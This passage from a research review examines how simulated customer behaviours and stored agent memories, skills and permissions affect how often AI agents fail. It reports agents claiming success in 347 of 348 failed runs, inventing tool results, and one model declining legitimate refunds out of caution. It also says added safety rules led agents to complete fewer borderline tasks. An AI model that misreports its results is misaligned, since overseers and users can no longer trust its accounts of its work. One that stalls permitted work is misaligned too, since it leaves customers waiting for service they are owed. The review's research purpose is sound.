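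Shim and colleagues did make that comparison, using 157 tasks from τ-bench and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants. Each agent attempted every task four times with each kind of customer, and an attempt succeeded only if the final database matched the correct one exactly. The averages below are simple means over the five models.

| Simulated customer | MultiWOZ, average | τ-bench, average | MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 mini | τ-bench, GPT-4.1 mini |
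|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% | 92.7% | 45.5% |
| Also asks for unavailable services | 54.1% | 26.7% | 89.3% | 41.7% |
| Drifts into small talk | 46.6% | 22.7% | 89.3% | 39.5% |
| Grows impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% | 90.7% | 45.1% |
| Sends very short or cut-off messages | 49.5% | 27.8% | 88.2% | 45.4% |

Small talk did the most harm and cut the agents' successes by an average of 29%. Agents that chatted with the customer were more likely to fail to book anything. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT model, often ignored the chat, and the simulated customer then complained, which used up more steps. When customers asked for something impossible, such as a window seat that the booking tool couldn't reserve, some agents repeatedly reread the tool documentation, and Qwen3-235B invented tool results more often.

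Very short user messages led agents to invent parameter names on MultiWOZ, where agents had to look up the documentation, but almost never on τ-bench, where the documentation was already in the prompt. Shim and colleagues suggest that this explains why such messages hurt results more on MultiWOZ. If so, including the documentation in the prompt could especially help users who write short messages.

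Two difficult customer behaviours together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects in ten of the twelve combinations of behaviours and benchmarks. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 mini lost 3.4 points to small talk and 4.5 to incomplete messages, but 16.6 when the customer did both. A broken tool might compound with a difficult customer in the same way, but these tests combined only user behaviours.

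The size of these drops also depends on how the researchers simulated the customer. When they only described the behaviours in the simulator's prompt, a customer who combined small talk with incomplete messages lowered GPT-4.1 mini's MultiWOZ score from 93.5% to 87.6%. With their own simulator, the score fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Nine human judges preferred the researchers' simulator in about 70% of comparisons, which makes it the more realistic of the two but doesn't show how often real customers behave that way.

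Training data may explain part of an agent's trouble with difficult users. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model only on conversations with cooperative customers. It then succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. When they also trained it on conversations with difficult customers, its success rate on requests for unavailable services rose to 85.7%, and its success rate with cooperative customers did not fall.

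*ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer support for online shops, simulated eight types of customer, covering every combination of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. GPT-4o attempted 20 tasks with each type of customer. Its success rate on a single run was 58.3% with calm, patient, clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. Averaged over the other traits, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 points, impatience by about 6, and anger by only 2 or 3. Anger may matter less because an angry customer can still say exactly what is wrong with an order.

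The researchers picked these 20 tasks because personality strongly affected them, so the differences would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. The sample is also small. With three runs per task, the minimum needed to compute pass^3, the 18-point gap would amount to 11 runs out of 60.

AgentWorld tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, as a customer-support agent with impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious customers. It ran 19 combinations of five tasks and four personalities 16 times each. The agent reached the right final state in 88% to 100% of runs for each combination and failed only 10 of the 304 runs overall. On the four tasks tested with all four personalities, the agent failed three times with the aggressive customer, twice with the analytical one and never with the others. These failures are too few to show that personality mattered.

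Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the customer's personality predicts failure as assessed by a model judge. The judge failed two of 19 single conversations, one with the impatient customer and one with the aggressive customer, both on a request to list recent transactions. But the agent reached the right final state in all 16 reruns of that task with the impatient customer, so the judge's verdict is weak evidence of whether she would get her list.

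The clearer difference is in the number of steps. In those single conversations, the agent completed a bill payment in 3 steps for the impatient customer, while the anxious customer kept asking for clarification until the conversation reached its 15-step limit.

None of these comparisons varied dialect or expertise. AgentWorld lets testers add a trait for technical skill, but its experiments didn't use one.

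### Whether a fault hurts some users more

| Study | Users compared on the same tasks | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | No, one kind of traveller | Corrupted searches as a setting in every test |
| Shim and colleagues | Yes, five kinds of customer | None |
| *ECom-Bench* | Yes, eight kinds of customer | None in the comparison of users |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, four personalities | Yes, in a separate test without results by personality |

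None of the four studies provides the success rates needed to show amplification. Qian and colleagues didn't pair their corrupted searches with clean ones, so their results can't show how much harm the corruption did. Agarwal and colleagues came closest, because they tested the same agent with both personalities and disturbances. In the disturbance test, they attribute 46% of the risk to system problems such as timeouts, 38% to altered or blocked tool calls and only 4% to misleading messages sent in the user's name. These figures are based on eight runs at each tested point and average over any differences between users.

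The user studies suggest that longer conversations could amplify the effect of faults by giving them more chances to occur. If each step involved one tool call with a 2% chance of failing, a 3-step payment would have about a 6% chance of at least one fault, and a 15-step payment about 26%. An anxious customer whose conversation took more steps would then suffer more from the same unreliable service, even if the agent handled each fault equally well for everyone.

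A fault could also do more harm with Shim's impatient customer, since an admitted failure can trigger an outburst. If the agent reports a timeout, that could add one turn to a patient customer's conversation and several to an impatient one's, as apologies and complaints follow. Researchers could test this by running the same five kinds of customers with and without injected faults.

A trait might also make one fault more harmful and another less so. If Ana anxiously asks whether her flight change went through, the agent may read the reservation again and discover that it didn't. The extra calls would expose her to more timeouts but protect her from a false confirmation. An overall ranking of users from easy to difficult could hide both effects.

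### Whether simulated users behave like people

The main objection to this research is that a language model playing an impatient customer may not behave like a real one. To test this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulator with 451 people, who played the customers in 165 tasks. They compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

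The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. This 14-point difference is as large as many drops researchers have produced by injecting faults.

People were briefer and less polite than simulated users. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated the user, and polite messages made up 15% of people's turns but 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give more details at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, whereas simulated users often suggested another approach, such as looking up an order by email address.

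A customer who suggests a new approach does part of the agent's recovery for it, so tests that combine faults with simulated customers may make agents look better at recovering than they are. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions over whole conversations rather than only in the turns after an error.

Simulated users could bias a comparison between user types in either direction. Simulators that all sound alike would understate the differences between people, but a prompt that demands an angry, impatient and vague customer might produce one more extreme than most shops ever get. Correcting the prompt isn't easy. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite a prompt for GPT-5 mini, some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a test of 50 tasks.

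Participants' judgments of success also differed from τ-bench's scores. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. People aren't always the better judges, though, since a user may be satisfied with a wrong booking until she reaches the airport.

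The participants were acting out someone else's problem, so they may have been calmer than customers with their own money at stake. They also came mainly from one English-speaking American population, so the results can't show how an agent serves speakers of different dialects. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues (2026) of demographic disparities in simulated τ-bench users.

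Some evidence supports simulating users' personalities. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with studies of real participants, in situations where the person's goals partly conflicted with the AI's. The simulations reproduced broad personality types fairly well but seemed to miss how strongly people react to the AI's visible characteristics. This matters for fault tests because a fault can change how competent or honest an agent seems.

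A simulator can also sound like its persona without acting like it, for example by writing like an impatient customer but patiently answering ten questions. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 2,460 tasks and found that a model's faithfulness to a persona in conversation didn't predict its faithfulness in actions. Automatic checks may not catch such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulators to see whether quality scores would detect the change. Its persona score rated the unaltered simulator higher in at most 75% of pairs. When the alteration made the simulator favour the agent, the figure was only 50%, the rate expected by chance.

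Sorting users into fixed types is a simplification. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) analysed three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users and found that about 74% of the variation in the psychological traits they expressed came from differences between the same person's posts in different contexts. Some of this is probably measurement error, which the paper's method doesn't separate from real change. Its two ways of scoring the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Still, the same user may be patient when planning a holiday and furious when rebooking from the departure gate. A test result for "impatient users" may therefore apply to anyone in a frustrating situation.

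### Users who adapt to the agent

Users also change what they ask for as they learn what an agent can do, and this can reverse a comparison between models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. Two models both write usable routine emails 90% of the time, but the better one produces excellent drafts far more often and succeeds on 70% of difficult emails, against 30% for the weaker one. Users who receive an excellent draft bring a difficult request next. In the second round, the better model succeeds 72.2% of the time and the weaker one 83.3%, because most of the better model's users have moved on to difficult emails.

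The same mechanism can hide a failure. Suppose a change to a booking tool makes an agent fail on 70% of group bookings, while it still completes 90% of single ones. If half of all requests are for groups, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Once users learn to book group trips elsewhere and only a tenth of requests are for groups, its success rate rises to 84%, even though the fault has not been fixed. Experienced travellers may learn to avoid the fault quickly, while newcomers keep running into it for longer.

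A fixed set of requests would expose the broken tool, because the requests don't change when users lose confidence, but it would miss the harm caused by users' reactions. For example, Ana might see no confirmation, ask again in different words and end up with two tickets. Li therefore recommends that live experiments report overall success, which kinds of tasks users attempted and how well the model did on each kind.

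Li also describes this feedback with a simple linear model. γ_P measures how strongly the agent's reply changes the user's next message, and γ_M measures how strongly that message changes the agent's next reply. In this model, each full exchange multiplies an early disturbance by γ_P × γ_M. After three exchanges, a product of 0.5 leaves one-eighth of the disturbance, while a product of 1.5 more than triples it.

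A user who calmly repeats the original request would have a low γ_P and dampen an early error, while one who changes the request after every odd reply would have a high γ_P and could amplify it. Li uses the model to study how uncertain an experiment's results become, but doesn't estimate the two numbers for real users. Real conversations also don't stay linear, because a customer who gets annoyed enough will leave.

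## How stored memories, skills and permissions spread or limit a failure

An agent puts what it has stored about its user into its tool calls, so an outdated profile can cause a wrong action. If Ben's profile is outdated, a film recommender suggests the wrong film, but an agent may send his parcel to his old address. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such stored state "executable context" and argues that the same change event can be harmless for one user and disruptive for another because of what each user's agent has stored.

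They support this with an argument, an invented example and a simulation. Other researchers have run controlled tests on parts of the chain, mainly memories and skills.

### Five kinds of stored state

The table follows the parts of user-conditioned state, with hypothetical examples.

| Stored state | How it gets there | How the agent uses it | A change that makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | The harness saves notes or whole conversations after a session. | The harness looks up notes that resemble the new request and adds them to the model's text. | Ana gets a passport in a new name. |
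| Learned skills | The agent or a person writes down a procedure that worked, sometimes with a script. | The agent loads the skill that fits the task and follows it. | The airline's booking tool requires an extra field. |
| Tool settings | Someone connects a tool and chooses its address, version and defaults. | The harness applies them to every call. | The airline switches off the old version. |
| Permissions | Ben lets his agent pay without asking. | The harness allows or blocks each call. | The seat tool, once free, starts charging. |
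| Policies | The user, an employer or a regulator sets a rule. | The model reads the rule as text, or a program checks each action against it. | Ben's employer lowers its hotel limit. |

Memories and skills reach the model as text. Outdated text can mislead the model, but the model can also detect the error. Permissions usually work in the harness's code, so they hold even when the model is wrong. If Ben's agent can't spend more than €100 without his approval, it can't mistakenly buy a €500 ticket on its own.

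An agent's stored memories, skills and permissions also depend on one another. Qian and colleagues point out that a memory can contain a tool's old format, and a skill can depend on a tool that no longer exists. A new privacy rule can forbid keeping a memory that was acceptable when the agent saved it. One change can therefore make several pieces of stored state wrong, and correcting one does not correct the others.

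### A renamed field and two users

Qian and colleagues illustrate amplification with a thought experiment about an agent that handles reimbursements. The agent uses an online service with a setting for how long to keep reports. An update changes this setting from `"retention_days": 30` to `"report_retention_policy": "strict"`. The agent can't fix this by swapping the names, because the value has also changed from a number to a word, and "strict" doesn't specify a number of days.

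If a user has no stored skill, the agent may stop and return an error about a missing field. The user loses one request and knows that it failed.

Another user has a stored skill, `generate_monthly_report`, which calculates retention dates from the old field. Her month could go like this:

1. The skill looks for `retention_days` and fails.
2. The agent tries to repair the call and makes up data that doesn't fit the new interface.
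3. Some of the bad data ends up in the report tables.
4. A later compliance check still applies the old 30-day assumption, although the rule has changed.

Qian and colleagues note that an ordinary success rate would show only whether the agent restored the service. It would not record the damaged tables or the outdated rule.

The stored skill can do all this damage only if the agent also has permission to write to the tables and something accepts the invalid data. With read-only access, the second user would also get an error message and undamaged reports. The contrast also assumes that the agent stops when it has no skill to follow, but some agents would improvise a repair for the first user too. The example illustrates how amplification could happen and doesn't show how often it does.

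### Memories that are out of date

The best evidence that agents act on outdated memories comes from *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), which tested agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance over series of four to six sessions. In a typical support case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. The amount changes in a later session. In the final session the agent has to pay the latest amount, and an end-state check shows whether it did.

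A program made sure that the amount did not appear in the final request or the tools' data. Agents without memory succeeded on only 0% to 5% of these tasks, so any agent that succeeded was using what it had stored.

The researchers compared several kinds of memory. One gave the model the full transcripts of earlier sessions. Another had a language model rewrite a running summary after each session. A third kept a list of facts and overwrote a fact when it changed. A retrieval memory kept everything and looked up the passages most similar to the new request. The table gives the success rate on tasks that involved a changed fact, as a simple average over the three domains.

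| Model | Full transcripts | Rewritten summary | Overwritten facts | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 93% | 91% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 72% |

Retrieval did badly because the old and new amounts were about equally similar to the request, and nothing marked which came later. Its results also varied widely between domains and between repetitions. With retrieval, Haiku succeeded on 95% of the IT tasks but 30% of the personal assistance tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three repetitions of the same customer support experiment. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, also did worse with retrieval in the one domain where the researchers tested it, scoring 75%, compared with 100% with either the summary or the overwritten facts.

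An earlier round with GPT-4.1 mini comes close to measuring amplification. With retrieval, the agent succeeded on 93% of tasks that needed a single unchanged fact but only 50% of those that needed a changed one, a drop of 43 points. With a memory that overwrote old facts, there was no drop, and the rates were 78% and 90%. The experiment compared two memory designs rather than two users, and the changed and unchanged facts came from different tasks. But users of different products do have different memories, and so do two users of the same product if one has moved house three times and the other never has.

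Agents also failed when they had the right information. In 55 of the tasks with a changed fact, the retrieved text included the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the other 25 ignored memories, which is probably too harsh, because in some of these runs the agent sensibly asked the user which value was right, and this counted as a failure. Their program for tracing values also missed some that the agent had reformatted. When a person checked 100 cases, the program was wrong in seven, each time because it had overlooked a value the agent used.

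The researchers also injected outdated records into the memories of the customer support agents. At the higher of two injection rates, success fell by 25 points for a memory that combined retrieval with overwritten facts. Only this drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With overwritten facts alone, success fell by 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, but by at most 5 points when hand-written patterns did, because the patterns rejected many of the bad records. However, the researchers had to tune the patterns for each domain.

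In these tests the user states the new value outright. In ordinary life, people often mention something that makes an old memory wrong without pointing out the conflict. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg. The assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes without being told to forget that he cycles.

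Chao and colleagues asked each model three kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the complete conversation history, performed best.

| Share of correct answers | Does the old fact still hold? | Request that depends on the new fact | Request that assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact replaces the old one, such as a new home city | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| The new fact rules out the old one indirectly, such as the broken leg | 69% | 55% | 14% |

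The model often planned around a fact that it could identify as outdated. The last column is less convincing. If a user with a broken leg says he rides every day and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, his statement is the most recent evidence about whether he rides. A good assistant might ask about the leg, but providing the plan isn't clearly a memory error. Some other cases are also debatable, such as one that treats a bark scorpion in a user's boot as proof that he no longer lives in Portland, when he might be on holiday.

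Four of the five memory products that Chao and colleagues added to GPT-4o mini lowered its overall score on STALE, which was 8.7% without them. The fifth, LightMem, raised it to 17.8%. When a new fact arrived, LightMem found the outdated memory among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating. When it didn't mark one, both versions stayed in the store. STALE tests written answers, so it doesn't measure how often these conflicting memories lead to a wrong booking or payment.

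### Skills that break when tools change

A stored skill can improve an agent's work a lot, which is why people keep using old ones. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote skills for using public software projects and tested some of them on ten tasks with GPT-5.4. The average quality score rose from 5.9 out of 10 without the skills to 8.7 with them. Giving the model the project's source code worked just as well but took five times as much text.

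Duan and colleagues then studied how software changes affect skills by comparing each of 105 new releases from 57 projects with the skills written for the previous release. Every release made part of the skills wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines. No error message marks these lines, and the agent can still find, load and follow the skill. The team deliberately picked releases likely to affect the skills, so the results don't show how often an ordinary update makes skills outdated.

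The main experiment tested whether agents could repair the skills when given the full list of changes to the software. If G is the set of outdated lines and R the set of lines that the agent changed or removed, the score is:

F₁ = 2 |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

For example, if a skill set has 92 outdated lines and the agent changes 100 lines, 70 of them outdated, the score is 2 × 70 / (92 + 100) ≈ 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the six models, at 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 lowest, at 29.9%. GPT-5.4 fixed more outdated lines than any other model, about three-quarters of them, but nearly half of its edits were to lines the release hadn't made outdated. MiniMax fixed fewer than a quarter of the outdated lines.

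On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files to edit raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the problem. The score counts a line as fixed once the old wording is gone, even if the new wording is wrong. Language models separately scored the quality of the replacements.

Duan and colleagues show that skills go out of date and that agents repair them unreliably, but they didn't run the outdated or repaired skills on real tasks. It is plausible that an outdated skill makes its owner's tasks fail more often than those of someone without one, but neither their experiment nor the reimbursement example tests this.

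Outdated knowledge can also affect a user without stored skills, because the model itself learned old interfaces in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write a short program for each of 270 changes to popular Python libraries (collections of ready-made code), all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Given only a note describing the change, the models used the new function at least partly in 74.6% of cases, and 42.6% of those programs ran. Only about a third of all attempts, then, both used the new function and ran. Many of the models are old and small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so current ones would probably do better.

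This kind of outdated knowledge affects everyone who uses the same model. A user's stored skills can amplify the effect of one change by adding a second source of old information, and dampen the effect of another if they are current and correct the model's mistake.

Repairs can also damage a skill. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how an agent that edits a skill after every failure can gradually fit it to the latest case, fill it with incidental details, or overwrite guidance that was still useful. For example, if Ben's agent pays in the wrong currency for a trip to Lisbon, it might add "always pay in euros" to its booking skill, which would be wrong for his next trip, to London. *SKILL-KD* keeps a log that links each rule to the cases behind it, so the agent can check why a rule was added before replacing it.

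### Removing old versions or letting them expire

Outdated memories do less harm if the agent never sees them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several ways to filter them out, using 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Search by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of test questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

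Sorting the results usually left the old version in them, one place lower. One of the two models that answered from these results did worse with the sorted list than with the unsorted one. In a cleaner comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question, so a memory test that scores only the top result would have rated them equal. But one method also removed the outdated versions from the rest, which raised the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points when the results carried no dates.

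The harness must detect that a new sentence is about the same thing as an old fact before it can overwrite that fact. One common method treats two sentences as the same fact if they are similar enough. This method put the current fact first 85.9% of the time when every sentence gave the person's full name, but only 51.3% when later sentences used a short form such as a surname. Overwriting can also destroy correct information, for example if Ana's agent mistakes her office address for a new home address and replaces the correct one.

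Marking the old version of a fact as outdated is safer than deleting it, because a person or program can undo a wrong mark. But the mark must affect what the agent retrieves from memory. Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely used memory system, marks facts as outdated but ignores the marks in its default search.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that sets such marks and acts on them. When a new fact arrives, CUPMEM also searches for memories that the fact might affect indirectly, as a broken leg affects a commute. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from requests that assumed the old fact. On requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, which most resemble everyday use, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43% on the two kinds of conflict, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. *When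 Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) instead presents a method that repairs a response when it still relies on an old fact, although its results support only that kind of repair and not the updating of memories in general.

Another option is to let memories expire. Murshed tested a mild version that lowers the search scores of older facts. The current fact ranked first 78.4% of the time, compared with 46.4% when ranking by similarity alone. Age is a crude guide, though, because Ana's date of birth will never change, while yesterday's fare may already be wrong. The user with the broken leg will probably cycle again in a few months, so the memory of the injury should expire, but not the memory of the commute. A harness could give each kind of fact its own lifetime, but somebody would have to choose the lifetimes.

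### Checking a skill or a tool before using it

Skills can carry a version tag that records which release of a tool they were written for. If the reimbursement skill were tagged "version 2" and the service reported version 3, the agent could check the skill before running it. Qian and colleagues simulated this for a user with outdated skills, assuming that an agent that noticed version tags was more likely to repair its skills than one that made repairs only after an error. After an interface change, the agent that noticed tags failed on 17% of the tasks it had previously completed, and the other failed on 50%. This difference follows largely from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that tags work.

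A version tag also raises too many alarms, since most updates don't affect most skills. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program, SkillGuard, to extract the specific assumptions that a skill depends on. For example, a version number matters in an instruction to install exactly that version, but not in a comment. Checks that ignored this difference gave false alarms in 40% of the cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard gave none in 599 such cases, and with the best model it caught 76% of the known changes that did matter. It would probably catch a renamed field if the service announced the change, but it might well miss a field that kept its name and changed its meaning.

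Models that knew which assumption had failed also fixed the skill in one attempt 78% of the time, compared with 10% when they knew only that the skill was out of date. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the information could include the new value, and many repairs were judged by whether the new value had replaced the old one. A model that knew only that something was wrong may have had no way to find the new value.

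*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that current systems largely lack this kind of advance checking. It suggests that harnesses track how often each skill succeeds and retire those that get worse. Users who rarely run a skill would benefit least, because a skill that writes a monthly report gives the harness only 12 results a year to track. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, also recommends removing and merging skills as a collection grows, since choosing the right skill becomes harder than storing it.

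An agent can also reread a tool's description before each use instead of relying on memory. Ashik and colleagues' results suggest that this helps a lot but isn't enough. The share of programs that ran rose from 42.6% to 66.4% when the model had the full documentation as well as the note about the change. Prompts to reason first or to check the finished code raised it by a reported 11% more. The documentation in their test conflicted only with what the model had learned in training. They didn't test whether a model would also follow the documentation over a confident note in the user's own memory.

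### Remembered workarounds and narrow permissions

Stored state can also protect a user. If Ben's agent ran into a fault last month and saved the solution, it may get past the same fault today while Ana's agent, with an empty memory, is still looking for the cause. In some of Mishra and Mishra's IT tasks, the agent likewise had to apply a configuration fix, or return to a safe version of the software, that it had learned about in an earlier session. On the simplest of these tasks, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded without memory, succeeded 55% of the time with the overwritten facts, and succeeded every time with retrieval.

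The researchers made sure the agent couldn't find the answer any other way, so the zero was guaranteed. The result shows that agents apply a remembered fix, but not how much remembering it helps when an agent could work out the fix again. Workarounds also go out of date. If Ben's agent learned to use a more expensive travel site while the airline's own search was down, it may keep using that site long after the airline has repaired its search.

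Narrow permissions limit the damage a failing agent can do. In the reimbursement example, if the agent could read the report tables but not change them, its skill would still be outdated and its repairs still wrong, but the repairs wouldn't reach the tables. The restriction would also block correct repairs until the user approved them. Qian and colleagues argue that permissions and policies affect how far a failure spreads, but they don't measure this effect.

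Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, offers some indirect evidence. He kept the models fixed (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and changed only their context, meaning their instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and safety rules. Over 300 long conversations in customer support, health insurance and legal drafting, the results were:

| Context | Overall score out of 10 | Critical failures per conversation |
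|---|---|---|
| Vague role, poor tool descriptions, few rules | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Clear role, well-described tools, reference material | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| The same, plus refusal rules, escalation and confirmation before changes | 5.16 | 1.56 |

The same model can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it, but the study doesn't compare users or change a tool or a fact partway through. The software that scored the agents also comes from Bousetouane's company.

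The last row is weak evidence that safety rules don't help, because the difference is small and Bousetouane added several kinds of rule at once. The rules were also written instructions, which the model can misapply. The study didn't test permissions enforced by the harness, which would work differently. Bousetouane's explanation is that the extra rules made the agents more cautious, so they completed fewer borderline tasks.

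Mishra and Mishra saw the same kind of caution in Claude Opus 4.8. In their support tasks, it succeeded only 75% of the time with the full transcripts, while the three models in their main experiment had succeeded every time. It quoted the right refund amount but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor to confirm, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. An agent like this would be less likely to act on an outdated or planted memory, but it would keep honest customers waiting. Storing who approved each change along with the new amount might let the agent pay the legitimate refunds and question the others. Mishra and Mishra recommend showing the source and date of memories to help agents choose between old and new values, but they haven't tested this.

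## Testing the same change on users with different stored state

To find out whether a change hurts one user more than another because of what their agents have stored, a researcher has to apply the same change to both agents. Qian and colleagues propose building several stored user states, applying one change event to each, and comparing what happens to each user's tasks. They write the result as Q(𝒜, e | u), which is how well agent 𝒜 adapts to event e given stored state u. An ordinary benchmark reports only Q(𝒜, e), a single figure for all users.

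### Four conditions

Qian and colleagues require a benchmark to have:

- a change event, meaning that something outside the agent changes partway through, such as a tool's interface or a company's rules
- persistent state, meaning that the agent carries memories, skills or policies across the change
- effects elsewhere, meaning that the benchmark also measures what the change does to a different part of the agent, such as whether a tool update leads to a breach of a privacy rule
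- varied users, meaning that the same change meets different stored states.

The test has to apply the same change to every user. If Ana's airline renamed a field and Ben's airline switched off its booking tool, the agent's extra failures for Ben might come from the harder change rather than from his stored state.

The requirement to measure effects elsewhere in the agent is more debatable. If a renamed field broke Ben's bookings but not Ana's, that would already be amplification, even if no other part of either agent was affected. Measuring other parts shows how far the damage spreads, which is a separate question.

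### The audit of 15 benchmarks

Qian and colleagues listed 24 benchmarks and systems related to adaptive agents. They examined the 15 that had a suitable public test procedure, and none of these met all four conditions.

Three benchmarks of memory and skill learning (MemoryAgentBench, MemoryArena and SkillLearnBench) had both a change event and persistent state. WAREX and ReliabilityBench had only a change event, because they disturb the agent's surroundings but store nothing about a user. ToolSandbox and MemBench had only persistent state, and the other eight had neither. None of the 15 measured effects elsewhere or varied the users.

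This is a narrow negative result, as the audit acknowledges. The 15 benchmarks weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, finding none that met the conditions would be compatible with up to about 18% of all agent benchmarks meeting them. The list omits *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which injects events such as the compression of an agent's memory, and *EvoArena* (2026), which changes workflows, software and social settings over time. Both appeared in the two months before the audit.

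Two outside coders classified the same 15 benchmarks. They agreed on every benchmark about whether it measured effects elsewhere and whether it varied the users, but every answer was "no", so we can't infer much about how they would judge a borderline case. They agreed on only 12 of the 15 about whether the benchmark had a change event. MemoryArena's "yes" on that question is doubtful because the written rule requires an event from outside, whereas the audit credits MemoryArena for having several sessions and elsewhere recommends adding controlled tool or policy events to it.

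A separate survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), supports the general finding. It concludes that benchmarks for personalized agents test whether an agent remembers its user, but not whether it can recover when the remembered facts turn out to be wrong.

### Tests published since the audit

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to this kind of test than earlier work. The researchers built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

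An agent first completes a task on one version, then gets a similar task on either the same version, where its experience is still valid, or the other one. A third group of agents does the second task without having done the first. The services give no error message. If an agent writes "attendees" where the calendar expects "guests", the calendar accepts the call and stores an event with no participants.

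The table gives average success for six models. Incomplete documentation states the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, but not what the numbers mean.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The 49% comes from runs in which the tool definition shown to the agent already listed the new field or value. Agents with outdated experience mostly repeated their old call without looking anything up. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

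The harm also grew with use. In another test, where the final task depended on information from an earlier one, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. This is the best measured counterpart so far to the light and power users Qian and colleagues describe. However, the main measures all concern the changed tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm extends to other tasks or to safety.

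Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) do look at part of that spread in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, 352 tasks and 26 unannounced changes. Each of 20 models worked through every series of tasks twice, once keeping its memories and skills and once with both erased after each task. A model judge then checked which saved facts were still right.

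In 487 cases, an agent had correctly recorded every fact that a change then made wrong. On average, the agent had recorded only 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Meanwhile, 88% to 91% of the facts that the change didn't affect stayed correct.

ReScopeBench meets all four conditions if keeping versus erasing stored state counts as varying the user. It arguably does, because the light user in Qian and colleagues' own example is just someone with no stored skill. But this is very different from comparing Ana, who must approve every payment, with Ben, who lets his agent pay. The application may also be in a different state in each run by the time a change arrives, because each agent's earlier actions alter it.

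Other recent tests cover part of the design:

- Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, run the same tasks with stored state switched on and off. In seven of their 26 scenarios, a correction replaces an old fact, rule or procedure.
- *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) treats a new model as the change event and tests it on 48 stored histories.
- *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) gives each simulated user five changes of preference over four months. The researchers wrote those conversations in advance, so every memory system meets the same change.
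- *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which tool commands are valid and counts how often agents use the old ones. Persistent memory lowered the count for Qwen 3.6 27B from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

If the last increase isn't due to chance, the same kind of memory can reduce the effect of a change for users of one model and increase it for users of another.

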